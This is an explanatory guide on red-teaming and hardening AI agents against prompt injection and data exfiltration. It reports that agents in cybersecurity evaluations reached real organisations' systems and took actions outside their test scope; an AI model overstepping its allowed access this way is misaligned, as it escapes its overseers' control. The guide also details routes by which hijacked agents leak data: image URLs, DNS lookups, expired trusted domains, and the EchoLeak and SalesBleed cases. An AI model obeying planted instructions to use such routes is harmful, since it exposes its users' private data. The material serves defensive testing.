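# Red-teaming and hardening production AI agents against prompt injection and data exfiltration

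## How hidden instructions can turn an agent against its user

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from the people who run or use the software. When chatbots could only write text, a successful injection mostly produced an embarrassing reply. Companies have since connected the same models to mailboxes, file stores, web browsers and command lines, so a successful injection can now make a model send private data to the attacker.

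Teams that run AI agents red-team them, which means attacking their own product before an outsider does. They also harden the product by changing it so that fewer attacks work and the ones that do cause less harm.

### Agents, harnesses and the single stream of text

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, broadly defines an agent as software that interacts with its environment, takes in information and acts on its own towards a goal someone else has set. In current products, the agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools, which are functions it can request, such as searching the web, opening a file or sending a message. The model only produces text, so separate software, called the harness, has to run the search or send the message. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as a loop of ordinary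 code that queries the model, carries out any tool calls it returns, and ends the run at the right point.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the standing rules, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one prompt. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt, and submits the whole prompt again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request.

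The problem starts when the harness adds a tool's output to the prompt. If the tool opened an email, the sender's words are now in the same sequence as the company's rules and the user's request, all "glued together", as the software developer Simon Willison put it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The prompt has role labels, and Bolin lists four in falling order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Developers train models to give these labels weight, but a label is only more text in the sequence, and the model does not enforce it the way an operating system enforces a file permission. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

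A developer cannot just tell the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because most of the model's usefulness comes from following instructions in text. An employee who asks an agent to fill in a form according to the notes at the top wants it to follow those notes. The model has to work out from the text alone which instructions its user would endorse.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

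Many companies could now deploy an AI office assistant that reads an employee's mail and the company's shared documents, searches the web, and sends messages on the employee's behalf. The employee might ask it to summarise the inbox, pull last quarter's figures from a spreadsheet, and reply to a supplier.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the employee using the assistant. The employee types something meant to override higher-priority instructions, such as the company's rule about which files the assistant may discuss, and the company bears the harm. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, a shared file or a web page for the assistant to read. NIST calls the ability to plant them "resource control" and observes that the victim is often the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the attack to phishing, with the model in the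 place of the person who opens the fraudulent email.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to produce material that its developer has restricted, such as help with making a weapon. It doesn't require tools, a mailbox or a third party. The terminology has been muddled for years. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and he objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an earlier NIST taxonomy had classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy places both jailbreaks and direct injections in a wider class called "direct prompting attacks".

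Good results on jailbreak tests are weak evidence that an agent will resist indirect injection. A model can refuse every request for dangerous material and still follow a hidden instruction to forward a contract to the wrong person, because forwarding a contract is a normal task for an office assistant.

### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", a definition taken from NIST's catalogue of security controls. When an agent makes the transfer, it can look normal, because the assistant has permission to open the document and send mail, and only the recipient is wrong. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes this as a general property of attacks on agents, in which harm comes from combining actions that were each authorised.

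Security engineers look for such combinations by tracing paths from sources to sinks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the two terms to agents. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs one of each. A source in this sense is where hostile text comes in, not the folder that holds the private data. Lecture slides from UT Austin list emails, web pages and stale files as sources, and the command line, the network and cloud services as sinks.

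For the office assistant, the sources include incoming mail, any document an outsider can edit, and web search results. Sending a message is the obvious sink. Web access is another, since a request to an outside website can carry data.

Willison's "lethal trifecta", which he set out in June 2025, adds the thing worth stealing. It consists of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
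- the ability to communicate outwards in a way that could carry the data off.

Each of these is common and mostly harmless alone. An outsider cannot steer an assistant that reads confidential files but never sees the outsider's text. An assistant that reads the open web and can send messages may be steered, but it has no secrets to leak if it holds nothing private. One that reads both private files and hostile mail may be fooled, but it cannot leak anything without a way to send data out. An agent with all three gives the attacker a complete path, so a security review that checks each tool separately can pass every one and miss the danger. Willison was especially worried about users who assemble agents from tools by different makers, since no single vendor sees the combination. In the office assistant's case, a single mailbox that can both send and receive supplies all three parts.

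Some evidence supports this framing. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this type of leak, and reported that vendors had fixed almost all of the leaks, usually by blocking the route by which data left, though the models remained vulnerable to hidden instructions.

The trifecta only tests for data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be unsafe. NIST also lists attacks on integrity, where a planted instruction distorts the agent's output, and on availability, where it stops the agent from working. An assistant with no way to send data out could still give its user a false summary of a contract.

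### From a planted email to a leaked document

An attack on the office assistant might run as follows. At every stage there is something that could stop it.

1. An outsider sends the employee an email with instructions for the assistant worked into ordinary business text. An injection classifier, a separate model that flags content likely to contain such instructions, could hold the email back.
2. The employee asks the assistant to go through the inbox and deal with whatever needs doing. The harness fetches the email and adds its text to the prompt. A narrower request would have left the planted text less room, which is why OpenAI advises users against very broad instructions.
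3. The model treats the planted text as part of its task. Training against injection makes this less likely.
4. The assistant finds a confidential document and opens it. If the harness had given it only the files that the task required, there would be nothing to open.
5. The assistant sends the contents to the outsider. An egress control, a rule outside the model that limits where data can go, could block the message, or the harness could show it to the employee and ask for approval.
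6. The employee gets a normal-looking summary of the inbox and may notice nothing. A trace, the full record of what the assistant read, called and sent, would let a security team find the leak and prevent the next one.

The defences at stages 1 and 3 depend on a model judging text correctly. OpenAI found that filters like those in stage 1 usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it. It also described an email attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests when the user asked for in-depth research on the day's emails.

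File permissions and egress rules, at stages 4 and 5, are ordinary software, so the persuasiveness of an email doesn't affect what they allow. OpenAI compares this to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so a separate system caps the refund amount. The cap limits how much money the employer loses when the worker is deceived, but doesn't make the worker harder to deceive.

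### How testing an agent differs from penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. Typically, the tester finds a flaw and records the steps to reproduce it, the developers repair it, and the tester repeats the steps to confirm the repair. NIST defines AI red-teaming more loosely, as a structured, often adversarial effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. Much of the skill used in penetration testing also applies to AI red-teaming, but the assumption that a repaired flaw stays repaired is less reliable there.

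SQL injection, after which Willison named prompt injection, shows why. A website that pastes a visitor's text into a database command lets the visitor write part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this for every possible input by keeping the text separate from the command, so that the database never executes it.

NIST likens the flaw in language models to the one behind SQL injection. The comparison is fair about the cause, since in both cases data and instructions share a channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is a poor guide to fixing the problem. A language model only predicts the next token, he argues, and has no separate category of "instruction" for a developer to isolate. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security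 term "confused deputy", which means a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but in his view they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection in a language model. OpenAI takes a similar view. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

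Results also vary from run to run because the model's output involves chance. The same email and request can produce a leak in one run and a harmless summary in the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore recommends running several trials of each task. It also points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the harness together. A result may not hold after the team switches models, even if the rest of the code stays the same.

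*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures this variation. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's name for indirect injection against agents. Its staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long-superseded model from October 2024, with five malicious tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt, and the average rose to 80% with 25 attempts at each task. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 straight failures would have been less than one in a billion, and the second figure would have been practically 100%. Some attacks must therefore have succeeded easily while others failed almost every time, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that an agent can resist an attack.

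Training that lowers an attack's success rate is worth having, but it doesn't remove the vulnerability, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose new training cuts the success rate of an email attack from 10% to 1%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred such emails still has a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can also change their wording. The same model had become more resistant to known attacks, and the strongest one that CAISI tried against it, in a simulated office, worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time. Newer models are also vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made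 over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack on every model. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, so the choice of model still matters a good deal.

Ordinary penetration testing still works for the parts of the system that are ordinary software. If the office assistant has a rule against sending files outside the company, a tester can look for a way around it, the developers can close the gap, and a second test can confirm the fix. Testing the model gives only a rate of successful attacks, and somebody has to decide whether that rate is tolerable given what the assistant can reach. If it is not, David C says the task may not be a good use for a language model.

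## Deciding what to test and which attacker to assume

A success rate describes particular attacks by a particular attacker, so a red team has to choose both before it measures anything. It records these choices in a threat model, which lists the agent's sources and sinks, describes who might attack through them, and states what would count as a successful attack.

### Describing the attacker

The list of sources and sinks should come from the harness's settings and from traces of real tasks, because product descriptions tend to omit connections added later. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose owners reviewed its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's power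 to change contracts and approve payments.

The list should also include tasks that start automatically. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. If the office assistant sorts new mail overnight, the team has to test that job as well as the requests employees type.

For each source, the team then records what the attacker controls, what they know and how often they can try. Someone who emails the employee controls the email's text and timing, but not what the employee asks the assistant to do. A supplier who can edit part of a shared document can change that part after the employee has checked it.

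An attacker may not need to know much about the company's set-up. Attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote for a simulated workplace also succeeded in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments. In the public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, some families of attacks also worked across models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. An attacker can therefore practise on another system or subscribe to the same product and practise there. A sensible default is to assume an outsider who knows the product well but has no access to the company's own instructions or files.

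The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on how the injected text reaches the agent. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the team should assume many attempts. A supplier probably gets fewer, because someone is likely to question odd text that keeps appearing in a contract. An attacker who plants text on a web page once gets a try at every agent that reads it. The team should also note whether the attacker sees any result, since even an automatic reply can help them revise the next attempt.

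### Writing goals that a program can check

"The assistant leaks confidential data" is a poor test goal because two testers could disagree about whether it happened in the same run. CAISI's tests pair a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task", and an attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. For the office assistant, the goal might be that the text of a specific test contract arrives in a mailbox outside the company. A program can search that mailbox after each run.

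The check should examine the mailbox itself, because the assistant's account of what it did may be wrong. Recording how far a failed attack got also helps. If the assistant opened the contract and tried to send it, but an egress control blocked the message, the control worked but the model failed, and a single pass mark would not show that.

### The office assistant's source-by-sink table

The table below pairs each of the assistant's three main sources with each of three sinks. The assistant's answer to the employee counts as a sink because a false answer can cause harm even if no data leaves. Each cell contains a checkable outcome and a priority score. The score is the source's reach multiplied by the sink's harm, both rated from 1 to 3. Reach reflects how many people can write to the source and how often they can try. The scores are illustrative, and another company might choose different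 ones.

| Source | Sending a message (harm 3) | Requesting a web page (harm 3) | Answering the employee (harm 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail (reach 3) | The test contract's text arrives in an outside mailbox: **9** | The test contract's text appears in an outside web server's log: **9** | The summary gives a different payment date from the invoice: **6** |
| Web pages (reach 2) | The test price list arrives in an outside mailbox: **6** | The test price list appears in an outside web server's log: **6** | The answer recommends a planted supplier that doesn't meet the request: **4** |
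| Shared documents that outsiders can edit (reach 1) | The test staff list arrives in an outside mailbox: **3** | The test staff list appears in an outside web server's log: **3** | The answer gives a different revenue figure from the spreadsheet: **2** |

Testing starts with leaks that begin in the mailbox. If the harness asks the employee to approve outgoing messages but not web requests, the web-request test should go first, because the employee would have no chance to stop the leak.

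To score harm, the team needs the worst plausible outcome, which David C describes as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a design rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule is a good check on the table. A stranger cannot normally send mail from an employee's account, so an assistant that can do so while reading a stranger's email breaks the rule. The answer column is less clear-cut because a stranger can already tell the employee something false, although the employee may find it more believable when it comes from the assistant.

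Multiplying rough rankings gives only a rough order in which to test the cells. CAISI's injection tasks varied widely in both consequence and success rate, and it argued that a low success rate for stealing a large amount of data was no reason to ignore the threat. Every cell should get some tests, with most of the effort going to the highest-ranked ones.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

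Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe each threat under five headings:

- the system, meaning the whole application under test;
- the actor whom the testers are imitating;
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, which run from the broad stages of the attack down to its exact steps;
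- the weakness that makes the attack possible;
- the impact, or what happens as a result.

Their example is similar to the office assistant. A scammer (the actor) emails the user of an assistant that summarises mail (the system), and hidden text in the email (the technique) makes the assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which could lead to data theft or malware.

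Keeping the weakness separate from the impact is useful because one weakness can have several impacts and need more than one fix. The actor also need not be hostile, so a team that considers only criminals will miss some cases. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to deal with a forwarded thread in which a colleague once wrote "send this to everyone on the project", and the assistant might treat that line as an instruction.

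Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the potential impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could achieve it. The model's capabilities rule out some attacks. For example, testing a small model with encoded messages it cannot read wastes time. How the company uses the model matters more, because the same model poses far greater risks when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

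They also advise testing the whole system. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, and testing the model alone will miss flaws in the product's filters, databases and other software. In one operation, the team extracted private user data by combining prompt injections with the application's ability to run code. In another, the flaw was an outdated video-processing component, which the developers updated and isolated. For the office assistant, this would mean testing the software that opens attachments along with the model that reads them.

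Another lesson is to try simple attacks before mathematically optimised ones, because real attackers usually do. The paper cites an analysis of 100 web pages that may have been built to evade a phishing detector, where attackers used tricks such as cropping and stretching logos. Simple attacks are a good place to start, but a team that stopped there would have badly underestimated the risk, because CAISI's custom-made attacks worked far more often than the standard ones.

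The remaining lessons are about how to organise the work. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but red-teaming can find kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers. Automation covers more cases and helps estimate how often a failure occurs, but people still have to set priorities and judge specialised or culturally sensitive output. Offensive or biased content is common, and it is hard to score because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Data theft is easier to score because testers can check whether the contract reached the attacker.

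Bullwinkel and colleagues say a team must assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information it was given. They do not expect the work ever to be complete, so the realistic aim is to make attacks not worth carrying out, through repeated rounds of testing and repair. These are the judgements of experienced practitioners, and the paper gives no success rates to check them against. Their red-teaming operations also predate most of today's agents, although the advice to test whole systems has become more relevant as agents have gained tools.

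### Using published guidance to find gaps

A team that draws its own table will miss things. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, published one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name ten categories:

1. agent goal hijack;
2. tool misuse;
3. identity and privilege abuse;
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities;
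5. unexpected code execution;
6. memory and context poisoning;
7. insecure communication between agents;
8. cascading failures;
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents;
10. rogue agents.

The office assistant's table is missing at least two sources from this list, memory and third-party tools. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, a planted instruction could enter its memory on Monday and take effect on Friday, so memory needs its own row. Third-party tools need one too, because ASD's ACSC points out that tools can send instructions back to the model and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The ninth category suggests another test, in which the assistant persuades the employee to approve a harmful message.

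The list doesn't rank the risks for a given product, and its categories overlap. An email that makes the assistant send out a contract is both a goal hijack and tool misuse, and it also exploits trust if the employee approved the message. A team could run one test per category and report full coverage without ever trying to get data out through a web request.

CAISI's work is closer to a usable test plan. Its staff added injection tasks in which an attacker tries to make an agent run a malicious program, steal data in bulk or send personalised phishing emails, and published the code. These tasks run in simulated environments, so a company has to adapt them to its own tools. The US has no finished standard to test against yet. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) was still asking the public for ways to measure and improve agent security. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks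 on AI agents, organised around attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is open for comment until 18 December.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the source of David C's article, also co-wrote the ASD's ACSC guidance. The guidance groups the risks of agents into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An office assistant that can open confidential contracts would not meet that condition, however rarely attacks on it succeed. The guidance offers less help with testing, and it lists robust agent-specific evaluations among the things that still need developing.

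### What real attackers have done so far

Reports of attacks on agents often mix demonstrations by researchers, attempts by real attackers and cases in which somebody suffered a loss. The many demonstrations prove that an attack is possible against a particular product, but not that anyone has used it to steal data. The example incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe as "not theoretical risks" are of different kinds. EchoLeak, their example of a goal hijack, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found and reported. The "Replit meltdown" appears under rogue agents, their category for misaligned and self-directed behaviour, which doesn't require an attacker.

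The best public evidence of attempted prompt injection comes from Google, whose researchers searched the open web for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. They used Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. They searched it for familiar injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check what remained. The filtering was necessary because most initial matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection.

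Much of what survived was fairly tame. Some site owners had planted pranks, some wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others tried to keep AI agents away. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. A few pages had instructions meant to steal data, and several had instructions meant to make an agent delete its user's files, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individuals. The researchers did not find many of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

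They did find 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, and they expect attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. The post doesn't give the number of malicious cases, so the increase could be from a very small base. The search also excluded most social media and could miss unusual wording.

Press coverage was more dramatic. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered Google's study and one from the security company Forcepoint, and described the web as filling up with "traps" for agents. Google's account supports growing interest, but "taking hold" overstates the pranks and search-engine manipulation it describes. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into agents. That is a reason to expect more attempts,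 but it isn't evidence that anyone has used these tools to steal data.

Harm is harder to confirm. Google studied web pages, not the agents that read them, so its search could not show whether anyone lost data. Its post identifies no victims, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a company that keeps no agent traces may never discover a leak.

This evidence should slightly change the team's priorities for testing the office assistant. The attempts to promote a business belong in the cell where a web page distorts the assistant's answer. That cell scored only 4, but the team could reasonably move it up because people are already trying the attack. Mail should stay at the top, because a search of public web pages can't detect what attackers are sending to private inboxes.

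### Rules of engagement

A successful test attack can do the same harm as a real one. If the office assistant under test uses a real employee's mailbox, a tester who hijacks the assistant may leak real mail. The team and the system's owner therefore agree on written rules of engagement before testing starts. These specify what the testers may touch, when they must stop and whom they must tell.

For the office assistant, the team would create a fictional employee with a separate mailbox, file store and passwords that work nowhere else. It would fill the accounts with invented contracts and price lists, worded distinctively to make leaks easier to detect. The "outside" mailbox and web server in the table would belong to the team and sit on the same isolated network as the assistant.

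Events in July and August 2026 showed why tests should be isolated from live systems. After OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached another company's live systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents in six runs had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted had not noticed the access.

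The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in a single exercise. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs, although AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Anthropic had believed its tests were sealed. OpenAI (2026) also reported incidents involving its models at AISI and at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Adding up these announcements would overstate the number of incidents because, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the reports about its tests concern the same underlying problem.

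The agents in these tests had instructions to attack simulated targets, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The results are therefore more relevant to the red team's own tools, since many teams now use AI agents as attackers and give them similar instructions. They do not indicate how often an office assistant would behave this way.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) turns these lessons into rules for outside testers. By default, the test environment should have no internet access except to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it. The prompt should state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If it instead says there is no internet access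 and that is wrong, the agent may mistake a real system for part of the exercise. A monitor that has been given the limits should check each run in real time, stop it at the first violation and alert a person.

Checking a sample of logs afterwards is not enough to catch the incidents, which Irregular says occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular recommends checking before each run that fictional company names do not match real web domains, since people register new domains all the time.

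Isolation makes a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests of hacking ability need controlled internet access, and AISI now requires testers to justify that access case by case. Tests of indirect injection usually lose less realism, because the team can put copies of web pages, including the planted ones, on the isolated network. But the team can't learn from such a test whether an attacker could get a planted page to appear in real search results.

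The rules should also cover how to respond when something goes wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. Under the guidance, organisations should keep the evidence, strengthen containment before resuming, and notify both the affected parties and the government. The guidance's definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker directed the agent to take. A red team therefore has to use the full trace to establish whether an agent that crossed a boundary was following a planted instruction.

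If the team finds flaws in another company's product, it should report them privately to that company and allow time for a fix before publishing. Google, for example, pays outside researchers for such reports. The team should also agree in advance on who may see the traces, because the trace of a successful attack contains everything needed to repeat it.

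## Tracing the ways data can leave

The office assistant's table lists three sinks, but data can leave through a single sink by several routes. Even the assistant's answer to the employee can leak a contract if the window displaying the answer loads an image from an attacker's server. The team needs to list the routes through each sink and test each one.

Many companies run data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which scans outgoing mail and uploads for card numbers, confidentiality labels and similar patterns. It works best when an employee attaches the wrong file. An agent can reword or encode a document, or send a single figure from it, and then no pattern matches. In addition, a hosted assistant runs on its vendor's servers, so some of its traffic never crosses the company's network, where much DLP software runs.

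### How to check that a path is closed

The result of an attack test depends on both whether the model follows the planted text and whether the data then gets out. To check a path, the tester needs to test whether data can get out separately from whether the model follows the text.

The invented contracts in the fictional employee's files can serve as canaries, which are harmless planted records that show data has leaked if they appear elsewhere. The tester replaces the model with a script that always tries to send a canary to the team's own mailbox or web server. If the canary doesn't arrive, something outside the model stopped it.

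An empty log could also mean the receiving server was broken. The tester should first run the script with the control off, confirm that the canary arrives, then repeat the run with the control on. Any request from the assistant that reaches the server counts as a failure, even if the canary isn't visible in it, because a real agent could encode the data. The web and phone versions of a product may display the same answer differently, so the tester should check each one.

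A company that buys its assistant usually can't replace the model or switch off the vendor's controls, but its testers can sign in as the fictional employee and openly ask the assistant to send the canary to the team's server. If the canary arrives, data can leave by that path. If the model declines, the testers learn nothing about the controls behind it, and the company has to ask the vendor what would have stopped the transfer.

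### Images and links that load automatically

An assistant's answer can include the web address of an image, which the application requests to display the picture. Because an address can contain almost any text, a planted instruction can get the model to write private data into it. The request then sends that data to whoever runs the server, without the user clicking anything. Links carry the same risk in chat programs that automatically fetch a preview of each linked page.

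Data loss prevention (DLP) software has difficulty detecting data sent out in an image or preview request, because the request looks like any other image load. The application can prevent this leak by blocking external images and link previews, or by loading them only from approved domains. To test this, the tester scripts one answer containing an image hosted on the team's server and another containing a link to that server, then checks whether the server receives any requests before anyone clicks.

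This path has been public since at least June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated it against a Bing agent, according to Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

### EchoLeak and its successors

EchoLeak used an automatically loaded image to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an employee's mail, chats and files. The attack began with a crafted email, which Copilot could pull into its prompt while looking for material relevant to the employee's question. Any data Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk.

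Researchers at Aim Labs devised the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on Norton's community forum, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The post also says the flaw affected no users.

The official records are brief. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the flaw catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and says in one sentence that command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, which carries the data Microsoft supplied, points to an advisory titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) has the same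 title but covers a different flaw, published in May 2026. These records show that Copilot leaked data, but not that the attack came in through an email and the data left through an image, so the discoverers' reports are much more useful for designing tests.

The fix did not end this type of attack. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three more attacks on Copilot, all found by Cato AI Labs, a network-security company's research team. Each starts with an email that the employee doesn't have to open. In one, Copilot puts the data in an image address and Bing passes the request on to the attacker's server, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The other two use a link to a saved file and code that Copilot runs, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports. Microsoft blocked all three between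 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported an earlier case involving Bing, in which a flaw exposed company files and two-factor login codes. A list of approved domains offers little protection if one of them forwards requests to any address. Testers should check whether each approved domain redirects visitors or fetches outside content, and confirm that the canary can't reach the team's server through it.

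### Web requests and search queries

An agent that opens web pages can send data out in the addresses it requests. If it can also fill in forms, it can submit a whole document. Search queries are harder for an attacker to use because they go to the search company first, but they still disclose their contents to that company. Even with no attacker involved, an assistant that searches for a supplier's name together with "takeover price" reveals a possible takeover.

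Encryption hides the agent's web requests from DLP software unless the company decrypts its own traffic, and a short query rarely matches the patterns the software looks for. An egress control can limit the agent to approved domains or to addresses that a search engine already lists, which would exclude a new address containing a stolen contract number. The tester scripts one request with the canary in the address and another that submits the canary in a form. For searches, the tester has to check the harness's record of queries, because the canary would go to the search company, not the team's server.

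Lists of approved domains also go out of date. In 2025, researchers showed that Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records, could send those records to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted. Whoever bought the domain would have received the data. Varonis, a data-security company, said such a leak would not trigger alerts on outgoing traffic. Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses in Agentforce, according to a statement published by Salesforce Ben, a site that covers the company. A path check should therefore include who owns each approved domain and when its registration expires.

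### Domain-name lookups and SalesBleed

Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS) to get a numerical address. The lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner. Since the name can contain data, the owner may receive that data even if a firewall then blocks the connection. Each lookup holds only a short piece of text, but a password or the size of a deal would fit.

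Software that scans mail and uploads doesn't normally inspect DNS lookups, and a company can't block them all because almost everything on a network depends on them. It can, however, restrict the agent's environment to looking up approved names. To test this restriction, the team runs the name server for a test domain, and the script looks up a name in that domain that contains the canary. The tester needs to check the name server's log, because the web server's log would be empty if the firewall blocked the connection, even if the data had escaped through the lookup.

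Zenity's researchers found a way to send data out of Agentforce through DNS and named the set of flaws SalesBleed. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the entry point was Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that puts what strangers type into a public form straight into a company's customer records. The attacker needed no Salesforce login and no click from an employee. When an agent later processed the record during its normal work, instructions hidden in the record could make it retrieve company names and deal sizes and send them out. Zenity noted that the agent's query tool could typically reach accounts and contacts too.

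Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. The attack got around the trusted-address control, which removes unapproved links from an agent's output. Salesforce had already tightened that control after the expired-domain leak. A tester who confirmed only that the control removed ordinary outside links would have passed the product. The check has to cover all the traffic an answer can cause, including lookups.

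Human approval also had gaps. In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced that eight Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, would require a person's confirmation. All eight change something, but SalesBleed stole data by reading records. Few companies would want an employee to approve every read.

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that earlier in the year Capsule Security had found ways to use public forms to steal company data from Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and that both vendors issued patches. The office assistant is exposed in the same way if the company's website has a contact form that forwards submissions to the employee's mailbox.

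### Outgoing messages

Email can carry more data than any of the paths above, including whole files as attachments. DLP software works best on email, but it can miss a summary in the agent's own words, and the message comes from a real employee's account. Calendar invitations and forwarding rules deserve the same attention, because an invitation sends text to everyone invited and a single forwarding rule can send out all future mail.

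An agent's message can do harm before any data leaves. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that attackers could also use SalesBleed to make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Colleagues may well trust a message from their own company's agent, and anyone who typed a password into a fake login page would give it directly to the attacker. A rule that blocks only messages to outside recipients would not stop these posts.

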